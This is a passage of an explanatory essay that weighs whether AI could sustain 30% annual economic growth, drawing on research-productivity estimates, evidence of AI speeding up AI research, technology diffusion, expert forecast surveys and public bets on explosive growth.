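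Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, including calming a confused elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Sport could remain human without holding back other production, but rewiring could not, because a machine economy needs buildings, power lines and repairs. If robots could do that kind of work cheaply, machines could keep building machines even if people still preferred human teachers and nurses. Measured output per person might still grow much more slowly than the number of machines, because people would spend a rising share of their income on services provided by people.

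## The time needed to discover and install new technology

As long as production needs workers, 25 years of 30% growth would require total factor productivity to rise about 99-fold. Researchers would have to discover the improvements behind that rise, and firms would have to build and install the resulting technology. Both steps are slow at present, and discovery has been getting more expensive.

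### Every improvement takes more research than the last

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared American productivity growth with the research behind it. (This Jones is Charles Jones.) They start from an identity:

productivity growth = research productivity × research effort

They measured effort as spending on research, software and other intellectual products, divided by the earnings of a male college graduate. This gives the number of researchers the money could hire. The actual number is lower because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials, as the OECD notes.

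In the United States, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and 2000–2014, while productivity growth fell by a little under half. A given amount of research therefore produced about 1/41 as much growth. On average, research productivity halved every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

Research productivity falls steeply across the whole economy as well as within individual fields. The figures for the whole economy include new fields, so the decline continues even though new fields can take over when old ones run out of possible improvements, as electricity did from steam engines.

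The paper describes the pattern with a formula:

growth rate of A = α × S / A^β

A is again total factor productivity, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant rate. If β is positive, research effort has to be 2^β times as large after each doubling of A to produce the same growth rate. The ranges in the table come from two versions of each crop estimate.

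| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Research needed for the same growth after a doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Sales of listed firms, over three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Whole economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 | 13–110 times |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 23–150 times |

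Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet chips have by far the lowest β in the table. Research on chips got harder mainly because they improved by 35% a year and so went through many more doublings than wheat did.

Research productivity does not always fall. One of the two estimates for cotton shows it rising. In cancer research, it rose in the decade before 1985 and then fell. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006.

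### The research needed for 30% growth

A later version of the paper puts β for the whole economy at 3.1, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so 3 is a reasonable round number.

Suppose growth in output per person is to rise from 2% a year to 30%. Allowing for compounding, that is about 13 times as fast (ln 1.3 / ln 1.02), so research effort has to rise 13-fold at once. It then has to keep rising, because each improvement makes the next one harder. At 30% a year, income grows 706-fold in 25 years. If technology has to improve as much, research effort has to grow by a further factor of 706^3, or about 350 million.

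That number is too high, because β describes total factor productivity rather than income. Productivity has to rise only 99-fold, which would require research effort to rise about 1.5 million-fold (99^3.1), or 6 million-fold with the original β of 3.4. In either case, research effort would have to grow by more than 75% every year for 25 years after the initial jump.

People couldn't supply this much research, so machines would have to do almost all of it. The world has roughly ten million researchers, and turning all eight billion people into researchers would raise the number 800-fold. After the initial 13-fold jump, the remaining increase would sustain 30% growth for about seven years.

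The extrapolation assumes that β stays the same during a 99-fold rise in productivity, although the estimate of β comes from a period when productivity rose only about 3.5-fold. It also assumes that the mix of research stays roughly the same. If the whole economy had the β of computer chips, a 99-fold rise would take only 2.5 times as much research, plus the initial jump. Finally, it assumes that technology must supply nearly all the growth, which is false if machines can replace workers.

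Economists also disagree about whether ideas have become scarcer. Bloom and colleagues mention other possible explanations, including firms doing more research to defend their market position and cuts in publicly funded basic research. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim more directly by matching American businesses to their patents from 1977 to 2021. Patents per research dollar rose. A firm that increased its research spending by 1% got about 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more near the end. Firms with more new patents also grew faster, and that relationship didn't weaken. But the part of growth that patents can't explain declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, and that other forces, such as regulation or market structure,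 can hold growth back.

They acknowledge that patents are an imperfect count of ideas, and the ideas that matter most for growth may be ones nobody patents. Still, their result is a good reason not to treat β as a law of nature, but it doesn't make 30% growth much easier. If discovery is as productive as ever but something else stops it from raising output, many new ideas from AI would face the same obstacle.

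### A century of progress in a decade

In a March 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that ideas get harder to find but argue that AI will more than make up for this.

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold, so companies could run 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year.
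3. At some point, probably within two decades and perhaps much sooner, AI systems together can do as much research as all human researchers.
4. After that, AI research effort keeps growing. In the conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade. In the aggressive one, it grows 25-fold a year, or about 100 trillion-fold.
5. A century of progress in a decade requires far less than this. They calculate that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year.

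The fifth step uses the formula above, but MacAskill and Moorhouse raise S to the power of three quarters, because some researchers duplicate each other's work and doubling their number therefore less than doubles their output. They use a β of 2.4 to fit the same historical data. To make technology improve ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold and then grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade.

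At their baseline productivity growth of 1.25% a year, a century of progress raises productivity 3.5-fold. If that progress happens in a decade and capital keeps up, output per person rises about sixfold, or 19% a year. Growth of 30% a year would require nearly 150 years of baseline progress in the same decade.

| Outcome after ten years | Rise in productivity | Rise in output per person | Growth per year | Rise in research effort |
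| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A century of progress | 3.5-fold | 5.9-fold | 19% | about 1,000-fold |
| 30% growth | 6.3-fold | 13.8-fold | 30% | about 10,000-fold |
| Their conservative scenario | about 50-fold | about 270-fold | 75% | 10 million-fold |

Only the increases in productivity and research effort in the first and last rows come from the paper. The other figures are new calculations using the same formula and the standard growth model. Under that formula, 25 years of 30% growth would require research effort to rise something like 100 million-fold. That is ten times the increase in the conservative decade, but if research effort grew fivefold a year, the further tenfold increase would take less than two more years.

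If AI can do the work of researchers, the increasing effort needed to find new ideas is no great obstacle. The margin is so large that errors in β hardly matter. The weak point is the assumption that cheaper computing leads to proportionally more research. The estimate that costs fall tenfold each year is based mostly on the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, that price fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022 to about $0.04 less than three years later. This doesn't show that 500 times as many copies of the model would do 500 times as much useful research.

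They are also inconsistent about the size of the margin. They give a 10 million-fold rise for the conservative scenario in their table, but a 10 billion-fold rise in their conclusion. The argument still holds with the smaller number.

### Waiting for experiments

Jones objected that thinking is only part of research. Infinitely many theories can fit any set of facts, so scientists need new facts to choose between them, and gathering facts takes time. If an AI needed a bigger Large Hadron Collider to test its theories, the result would take a long time to arrive. Jones added that science often advances when surprising facts overturn accepted theories, and that better reasoning alone would not have supplied those facts.

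Growiec, McAdam and Muck (2023) ask how the evidence on ideas changes when research equipment is treated as a separate input. Fort and colleagues cite recent work in which researchers and equipment complement each other, so a shortage of equipment makes ideas harder to find. On that view, millions of AI scientists limited to today's laboratories would soon have little to do for lack of equipment.

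MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could look for overlooked results in existing data and replace some experiments with simulations, for example in materials science and robotics. When an experiment is unavoidable, they could put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing it and analysing the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Einstein didn't develop general relativity just by collecting data. They also cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has produced more than 200 million predictions. They estimate that experiments would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one year.

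AlphaFold shows how much experimental work a model can save, but it was possible because laboratories had already spent decades determining the protein structures it learned from. Many fields have no comparable data.

Another reply is that progress is an average across fields, so it could be fast overall if mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly, even if particle physics did not advance at all. This is less convincing for economic growth because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, a sector can shrink as a share of the economy as it becomes more productive, which is the weak-link problem again.

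Slow experiments hold back growth less if they can run in parallel. If a drug trial takes five years, an economy growing at 30% a year will be 3.7 times larger by the time the results arrive. But a thousand trials can run at once, and if their starts are staggered, results arrive continuously after the first five years. The delay holds back growth permanently only when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

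MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a more pessimistic model in which researchers run out of work that can be done in parallel. Each doubling of research effort then adds about 0.8 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. A 10 million-fold increase in effort raises productivity growth from 1.5% to nearly 20% a year, just enough for 30% growth in output per person. But growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade, and the model leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear once this difficulty is included. They still think such a decade is more likely than not, even after assuming that experiments and equipment raise the necessary research effort another tenfold.

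### How much AI speeds up research now

In his review of Davidson's 2021 report, Jones wrote that he did not see machine learning "anywhere close to taking over general cognitive functions". He wrote this before ChatGPT was released, and it no longer describes AI well.

The most detailed recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give speed-ups of between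 1.1 and 2.9 times. Across all developers' models, the speed-up is 1.4 times.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

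OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, do the company's research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
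| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says people are still central to AI development.

AI thus does a substantial part of the cognitive work in at least one field of research, and its share is growing quickly. The success rates also show why the overall speed-up is still modest. As with the air traveller's journey, a project would finish less than twice as fast if agents did 46% of it instantly and people did the rest at their old pace.

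A doubling in the pace of AI research is still far from faster technology in general. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, can often test an idea within hours or days, and can measure the results clearly against a benchmark. A battery chemist, by contrast, has to make the battery and wait for it to age. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how far it applies to more complex work. Charles Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI agents are beginning to make such decisions in AI research, where testing a bad hypothesis wastes few resources.

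The speed-up matters mainly for the timing of MacAskill and Moorhouse's third step, since faster progress in AI means AI can match human researchers in other fields sooner. It is much weaker evidence about the fifth step, in which research turns into technology. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) raised the possibility that AI is just one more layer on top of computers and will prompt fewer related inventions than earlier technologies did. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI can't rule that out, because it doesn't measure inventions outside AI.

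### From invention to use

New technology raises output only once people use it. When Bloom and colleagues' paper first appeared, the World Economic Forum's *We're not running out of good ideas* (2017) answered that the real difficulty was putting ideas into practice.

Discovering and installing new technology has usually taken decades. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them, on average, 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies spread faster. At 30% annual growth, output per person would double about 17 times in 45 years.

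*The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) explains why American factories took decades to electrify. Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply half until around 1920. Older factories had a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large motor brought only limited gains. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out new buildings around the flow of work, which made little sense while the old buildings were still good.

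Firms are taking up AI faster than this, though far from instantly. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Software can reach a new user in minutes, and an AI adviser on a phone needs no new building. Davidson suggested that AI could guide plumbers or factory workers through their tasks, which would raise output with the tools they already have. He noted that wages differ enormously with skill, so good advice might be worth a lot.

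Growth can be fast even if inventions take a long time to reach factories. If every invention took 20 years, a burst of discovery in the 2030s would produce a burst of growth in the 2050s. The limits on the growth rate are how much new equipment firms can build and how many changes they can absorb in a year. At 30% growth, output per person would double more than seven times in the 20 years it took to install a technology, so firms would have strong reasons to skip whole generations of equipment or find quicker ways of installing it.

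### Scrapped equipment and skills

Jones thought the pace of replacement was an argument against 30% growth. Doubling productivity every two and a half years almost certainly means new kinds of equipment. When aeroplanes replaced horses, people needed airports, supply chains and pilots, and had little use for stables and coach drivers. A thousandfold improvement on the aeroplane would presumably require an even bigger change, and would leave many useless aircraft, bankrupt businesses and redundant workers.

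Old equipment is a weaker obstacle to rapid growth than it first appears, because an economy that grows 13.8-fold in ten years can add new equipment without scrapping the old. If capital grows in proportion to output, equipment from before the boom makes up at most 7% of the total by the end. When workers are scarce, a firm scraps a working machine because its operator would produce more on a new one. But if machines need no operators, an old one is worth keeping as long as its output covers the cost of its energy, space and repairs.

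Skills are different, because people can't build a new career every two and a half years. A surgeon may train for more than a decade. At 30% growth, the economy would grow more than tenfold during that training, and the job might no longer exist by the end of it.

### Resistance

People who stand to lose equipment or skills will also try to prevent the change. Jones expected doctors and lawyers to resist being displaced, and thought governments were unlikely to dismiss most of their own workers, who often belong to powerful unions. Governments already struggle to help displaced workers at ordinary growth rates.

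New technology can be delayed even when no one opposes it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first American covid vaccine. The regulator had to announce its advisory meeting at least 15 days in advance, and held it almost a month after the trial results came out, even though officials were trying to hurry. In a month, an economy growing at 30% a year expands by about 2%, as much as the United States usually does in a year.

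Davidson agreed that politics could cause significant delays. He thought that where the law required a qualified professional, AI might do most of the work and leave the professional to approve it. Jones replied that any part of the task that still needs the professional becomes the bottleneck. This seems right for a surgeon who has to be in the room, but less so for a lawyer who can check a contract in a tenth of the time it takes to write one.

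Davidson's main answer was that resistance would have to succeed everywhere. If a single region let AI and robots automate its economy, its output would grow explosively. Other regions would then copy it, or it would eventually dominate world output.

How long this takes depends on the size of the region. The next table is based on growth of 30% a year in the permissive region and 3% everywhere else. The United States produces about 15% of world output, measured in purchasing-power dollars.

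| Region's share of world output at the start | Years until it produces half | Growth of its own output by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 30 | 2,400-fold |
| 1% | 20 | 180-fold |
| 15% | 7.5 | 7-fold |

Even when the region produces half of world output, the world economy grows by only about 16.5% a year. Without imitators, the region would have to grow by more than 30% a year for world growth to reach 30%.

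A small permissive country is therefore a poor route to explosive growth. It would have to expand hundreds of times over on its own land, and like Shenzhen it would depend on outsiders for machines, materials and customers. They could refuse to sell it chips or to buy its goods. A large country could supply more of its own needs and would overtake the rest within a decade, but it also has more doctors, lawyers and public employees who could vote against automation. Resistance seems more likely to fail through competition between large countries, since a government that blocked automation would see a rival's economy double every two and a half years.

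## What forecasters expect and what they have bet

Nobody knows how soon machines could do the last essential tasks, or how much resistance they would meet, but several groups have made numerical forecasts of growth. These are hard to compare because some cover total output and others output per person, and some cover the United States and others the world. Forecasting that growth will pass 30% in a single year is also a much weaker claim than forecasting that it will stay above that rate for decades.

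### Growth to the end of the century

The most systematic survey of long-run growth that Davidson could find came from Christensen and colleagues in 2018. A panel of peers nominated the experts, who worked in different fields and used different methods. Each expert gave a median and several other percentiles for average annual growth in world output per person up to 2100. Their combined answers had a mean of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. None thought there was more than a 10% chance that growth would average above 6%.

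Davidson inferred that the experts gave explosive growth less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%. This inference holds only for explosive growth that lasts, because the experts were forecasting average growth over about 80 years, which a short burst hardly changes. The table assumes 2% growth in every year outside the burst.

| Years of 30% growth | Average growth over 80 years |
| --- | --- |
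| 0 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 5.1% |
| 25 | 10.0% |

The experts' combined 90th percentile was about 3.5%, so even five years of 30% growth would raise the average only just above the range they thought likely. Benjamin Jones's 25 years of such growth would raise the average to seven standard deviations above their mean. The survey is therefore evidence against a long period of 30% growth, but not against the single year that Davidson's definition requires.

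The figure of seven standard deviations overstates the strength of the evidence. Respondents rated their own expertise at 6 on average, on a scale where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it and 10 meant a leading expert. The survey showed them growth rates for 1900–2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth, but gave them no information about earlier accelerations or about AI. It did not ask about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow when they are very uncertain, and the survey's practice questions probably corrected only part of that.

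Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at "more than 10%" in the main report and at about 30% in the outline of its appendices. The two figures are compatible, but someone who read only the main report might think his estimate was much lower than 30%. He also thought economic trends were evidence against explosive growth in the 20 years after 2021.

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Their forecast covers both steps, so it is bolder than the probability of explosive growth if AI can replace human labour, which is how later writers sometimes describe it. These three researchers had thought about AI much more than Christensen's experts had. But people who write long papers about explosive growth are more likely than most to take it seriously, so their estimates aren't a fair sample of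 informed opinion.

### Economists and AI experts in 2026

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked directly about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

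The respondents forecast average growth in total American output over two five-year periods. They first gave their overall expectations, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person at using it. The table gives the median forecasts.

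| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% annual growth means about 1.8% per person if the American population keeps growing at its 2010s rate of 0.7% a year. That is slightly below the trend of the past 150 years, but the forecast is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with.

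The economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of only 14%. More surprisingly, even if it came true, they expected growth of just 3.5% some 15 to 20 years later. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives the reasons from their written comments. New technologies have taken decades to raise productivity, and power plants, data centres and robotic factories take years to build. An ageing population and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Several economists noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Others thought output would suffer if many people left the workforce. That worry is odd, because in this scenario machines can do most of their work as cheaply.

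Their forecasts don't necessarily contradict the growth models, because even a few tasks left out of "most" could hold output back. But a forecast of 3.5% implies being very confident that those tasks will do so, or that adoption will be very slow.

The economists were less sure than their medians suggest. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges of answers, the chance that growth would average more than 10% in 2045–2049 was about 1% overall and 5% with rapid AI progress. The corresponding figures for AI experts were 1.4% and about 10%. Some experts forecast growth well above 10%, but the pooled figures group all growth above that level together, so they don't distinguish forecasts of 12% from forecasts of 30%. Among the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts, some expected major scientific breakthroughs before 2030. Others doubted that American GDP would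 still be a useful measure, since it might leave out production in space, or the United States might no longer exist.

It is unclear how well the sample represents each profession. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. Only two of the economists came from the well-known group. Weighting the economists by experience and continent made little difference, but weighting can't correct the results if those who declined hold different views from those who accepted. The survey also closed before METR and OpenAI published measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The 14% may therefore be out of date, though this affects the forecasts of growth under rapid progress less.

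### Forecasts for the next decade

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, mostly over about ten years. Twelve of them are below three percentage points, ranging from Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 points to 2.8 points from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. The other two are 18%, from Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30%, from a model that Epoch AI published in 2025. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a similar range, from 0.1% to 30%.

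Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will do. Acemoglu assumed that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that 23% of those will be worth automating within ten years, so AI affects only 4.6% of all tasks. Korinek and Suh got their 18% by assuming that machines will be able to do every task within 20 years. Each result could be correct given its assumptions.

The entries also measure different things. Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity, others are for output per worker, and Epoch's is for total world output. The two largest entries are full growth rates, although the column is supposed to show only the growth that AI adds.

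Modellers don't always believe their own results either. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch model, said that he did not "personally predict" average growth of 30% in the United States over the next ten years. He expected such growth to take longer, and wasn't sure the model was right.

Cunningham has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, which fits the published models. But Karger and colleagues found that their respondents disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. If they are right, better AI won't settle the disagreement until people see what happens to output.

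The boldest forecasts from the industry come from Amodei, who says annual growth could reach 10–15%, and Aschenbrenner, who says it could reach "30%/year and beyond". Neither gives a probability or says how long the growth would last.

Amodei also runs a company that sells AI and benefits when investors expect a lot from it. Moll and Imas mention motivated reasoning as one possible cause of unrealistic forecasts, but they give more weight to an innocent explanation, that people in AI companies see everything around them changing quickly and assume the rest of the economy will do the same. That seems plausible, because insiders probably know more than anyone else about what the next models will be able to do but have no such advantage in judging how fast hospitals or building firms will change.

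The research papers' funding is a weaker reason for suspicion. Open Philanthropy, which takes the risks of advanced AI seriously, paid for Davidson's report and supported Erdil and Besiroglu's, but it also funded the survey by Karger and colleagues, whose respondents were far more sceptical.

Moll and Imas themselves think growth above 10% is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10–15 years, and that 4–5% is a much more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They aren't sceptical about the technology either, since they believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. In their view, double-digit growth needs all of the following:

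- firms automate work quickly and across the whole economy
- people keep spending heavily on the goods and services that machines produce
- there are enough buyers for the output, and firms invest to produce it
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively

A list like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is. The conditions aren't independent, because AI good enough to automate most work quickly would probably automate much of research too. The last condition may not be necessary, since in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation growth reaches 30% with no technological progress, provided AI workers are cheap enough. The second condition is harder to dismiss because it is another form of the weak-link problem.

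Charles Jones takes a position close to that of Moll and Imas, at least for the near future. According to Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones argues in the journal's summer 2026 issue that AI's effects on growth will be modest for a decade or two. He expects AI to be "the most transformative technology of the modern era". But electricity and computers didn't lift American growth above its steady 2% a year, and growth might have fallen without inventions on that scale.

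"Modest" is the editor's summary, however, and it fits only one of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations. In the other, growth approaches 10% by 2040.

### Putting money on it

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of three separate wagers on growth in the United States. In August 2026 Moll accepted one of them, staking $40,000 against $10,000 from William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In the other two, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

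MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if American output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Each quarter's output per person is compared with the highest level of any quarter a year or more earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population includes only human beings, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The stakes rise with consumer prices. Nobody has put money in escrow, so payment depends on the bettors' honour.

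At odds of four to one, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. The odds suggest that one side thinks the chance is higher and the other thinks it is lower, but 20% isn't anyone's estimate. The side betting on fast growth may need to think the chance is well above 20%, because an extra $100,000 is worth less to someone when people are rapidly getting richer. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) called the disagreement genuine and sided with Moll.

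The bet's result will be informative about the early 2030s but much less about 30% growth. MacAskill would win if growth reached 15% in a single year, even if it then fell back. If he loses, that will be evidence against the view that the economy will double every year or so in the 2030s, but the estimates by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu run to 2100.

An earlier bet, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, concerns explosive growth itself. The economist Bryan Caplan gives the terms in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if, in any single year before 2043, either gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. The energy condition is a sensible addition because energy use doesn't depend on how statisticians value new products. Caplan also offered to bet against Barnett, although he expected to lose their earlier bet about AI.

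### Forecasters' records

There is little evidence about past accuracy to help decide which of these forecasters to trust. Morikawa (2020), in *Most long term growth forecasts by economics researchers biased upwards*, knew of no earlier study that had checked academic economists' forecasts of the whole economy. Morikawa compared ten-year growth forecasts that Japanese economists made in 2006 and 2007 with actual growth, and found that most were too high. Because the study covers one country in one decade, which included the global financial crisis, it gives only a small reason to distrust optimism about ordinary growth, and it hardly bears on whether growth could be ten times as fast.

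Superforecasters have better records. Most of those in the survey by Karger and colleagues qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and such forecasters have stayed accurate for several years. But the tournament covered geopolitical events, and accuracy on those may not carry over to growth in the 2040s. No frontier economy has sustained 30% annual growth, so nobody has a record of predicting it.

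Hardly any of these forecasts is about 30% growth in output per person for 25 years. Those by Davidson, by Erdil and Besiroglu, and by Barnett require only one year of explosive growth. Christensen's experts come closest to covering 25 years, because that much growth would have raised the average rate they were forecasting to about 10%, and all of them gave that less than a one-in-ten chance. Someone who accepts even odds of one explosive year would still have to multiply that probability by the chance that the growth continues for another 24 years, which none of these forecasters has estimated.
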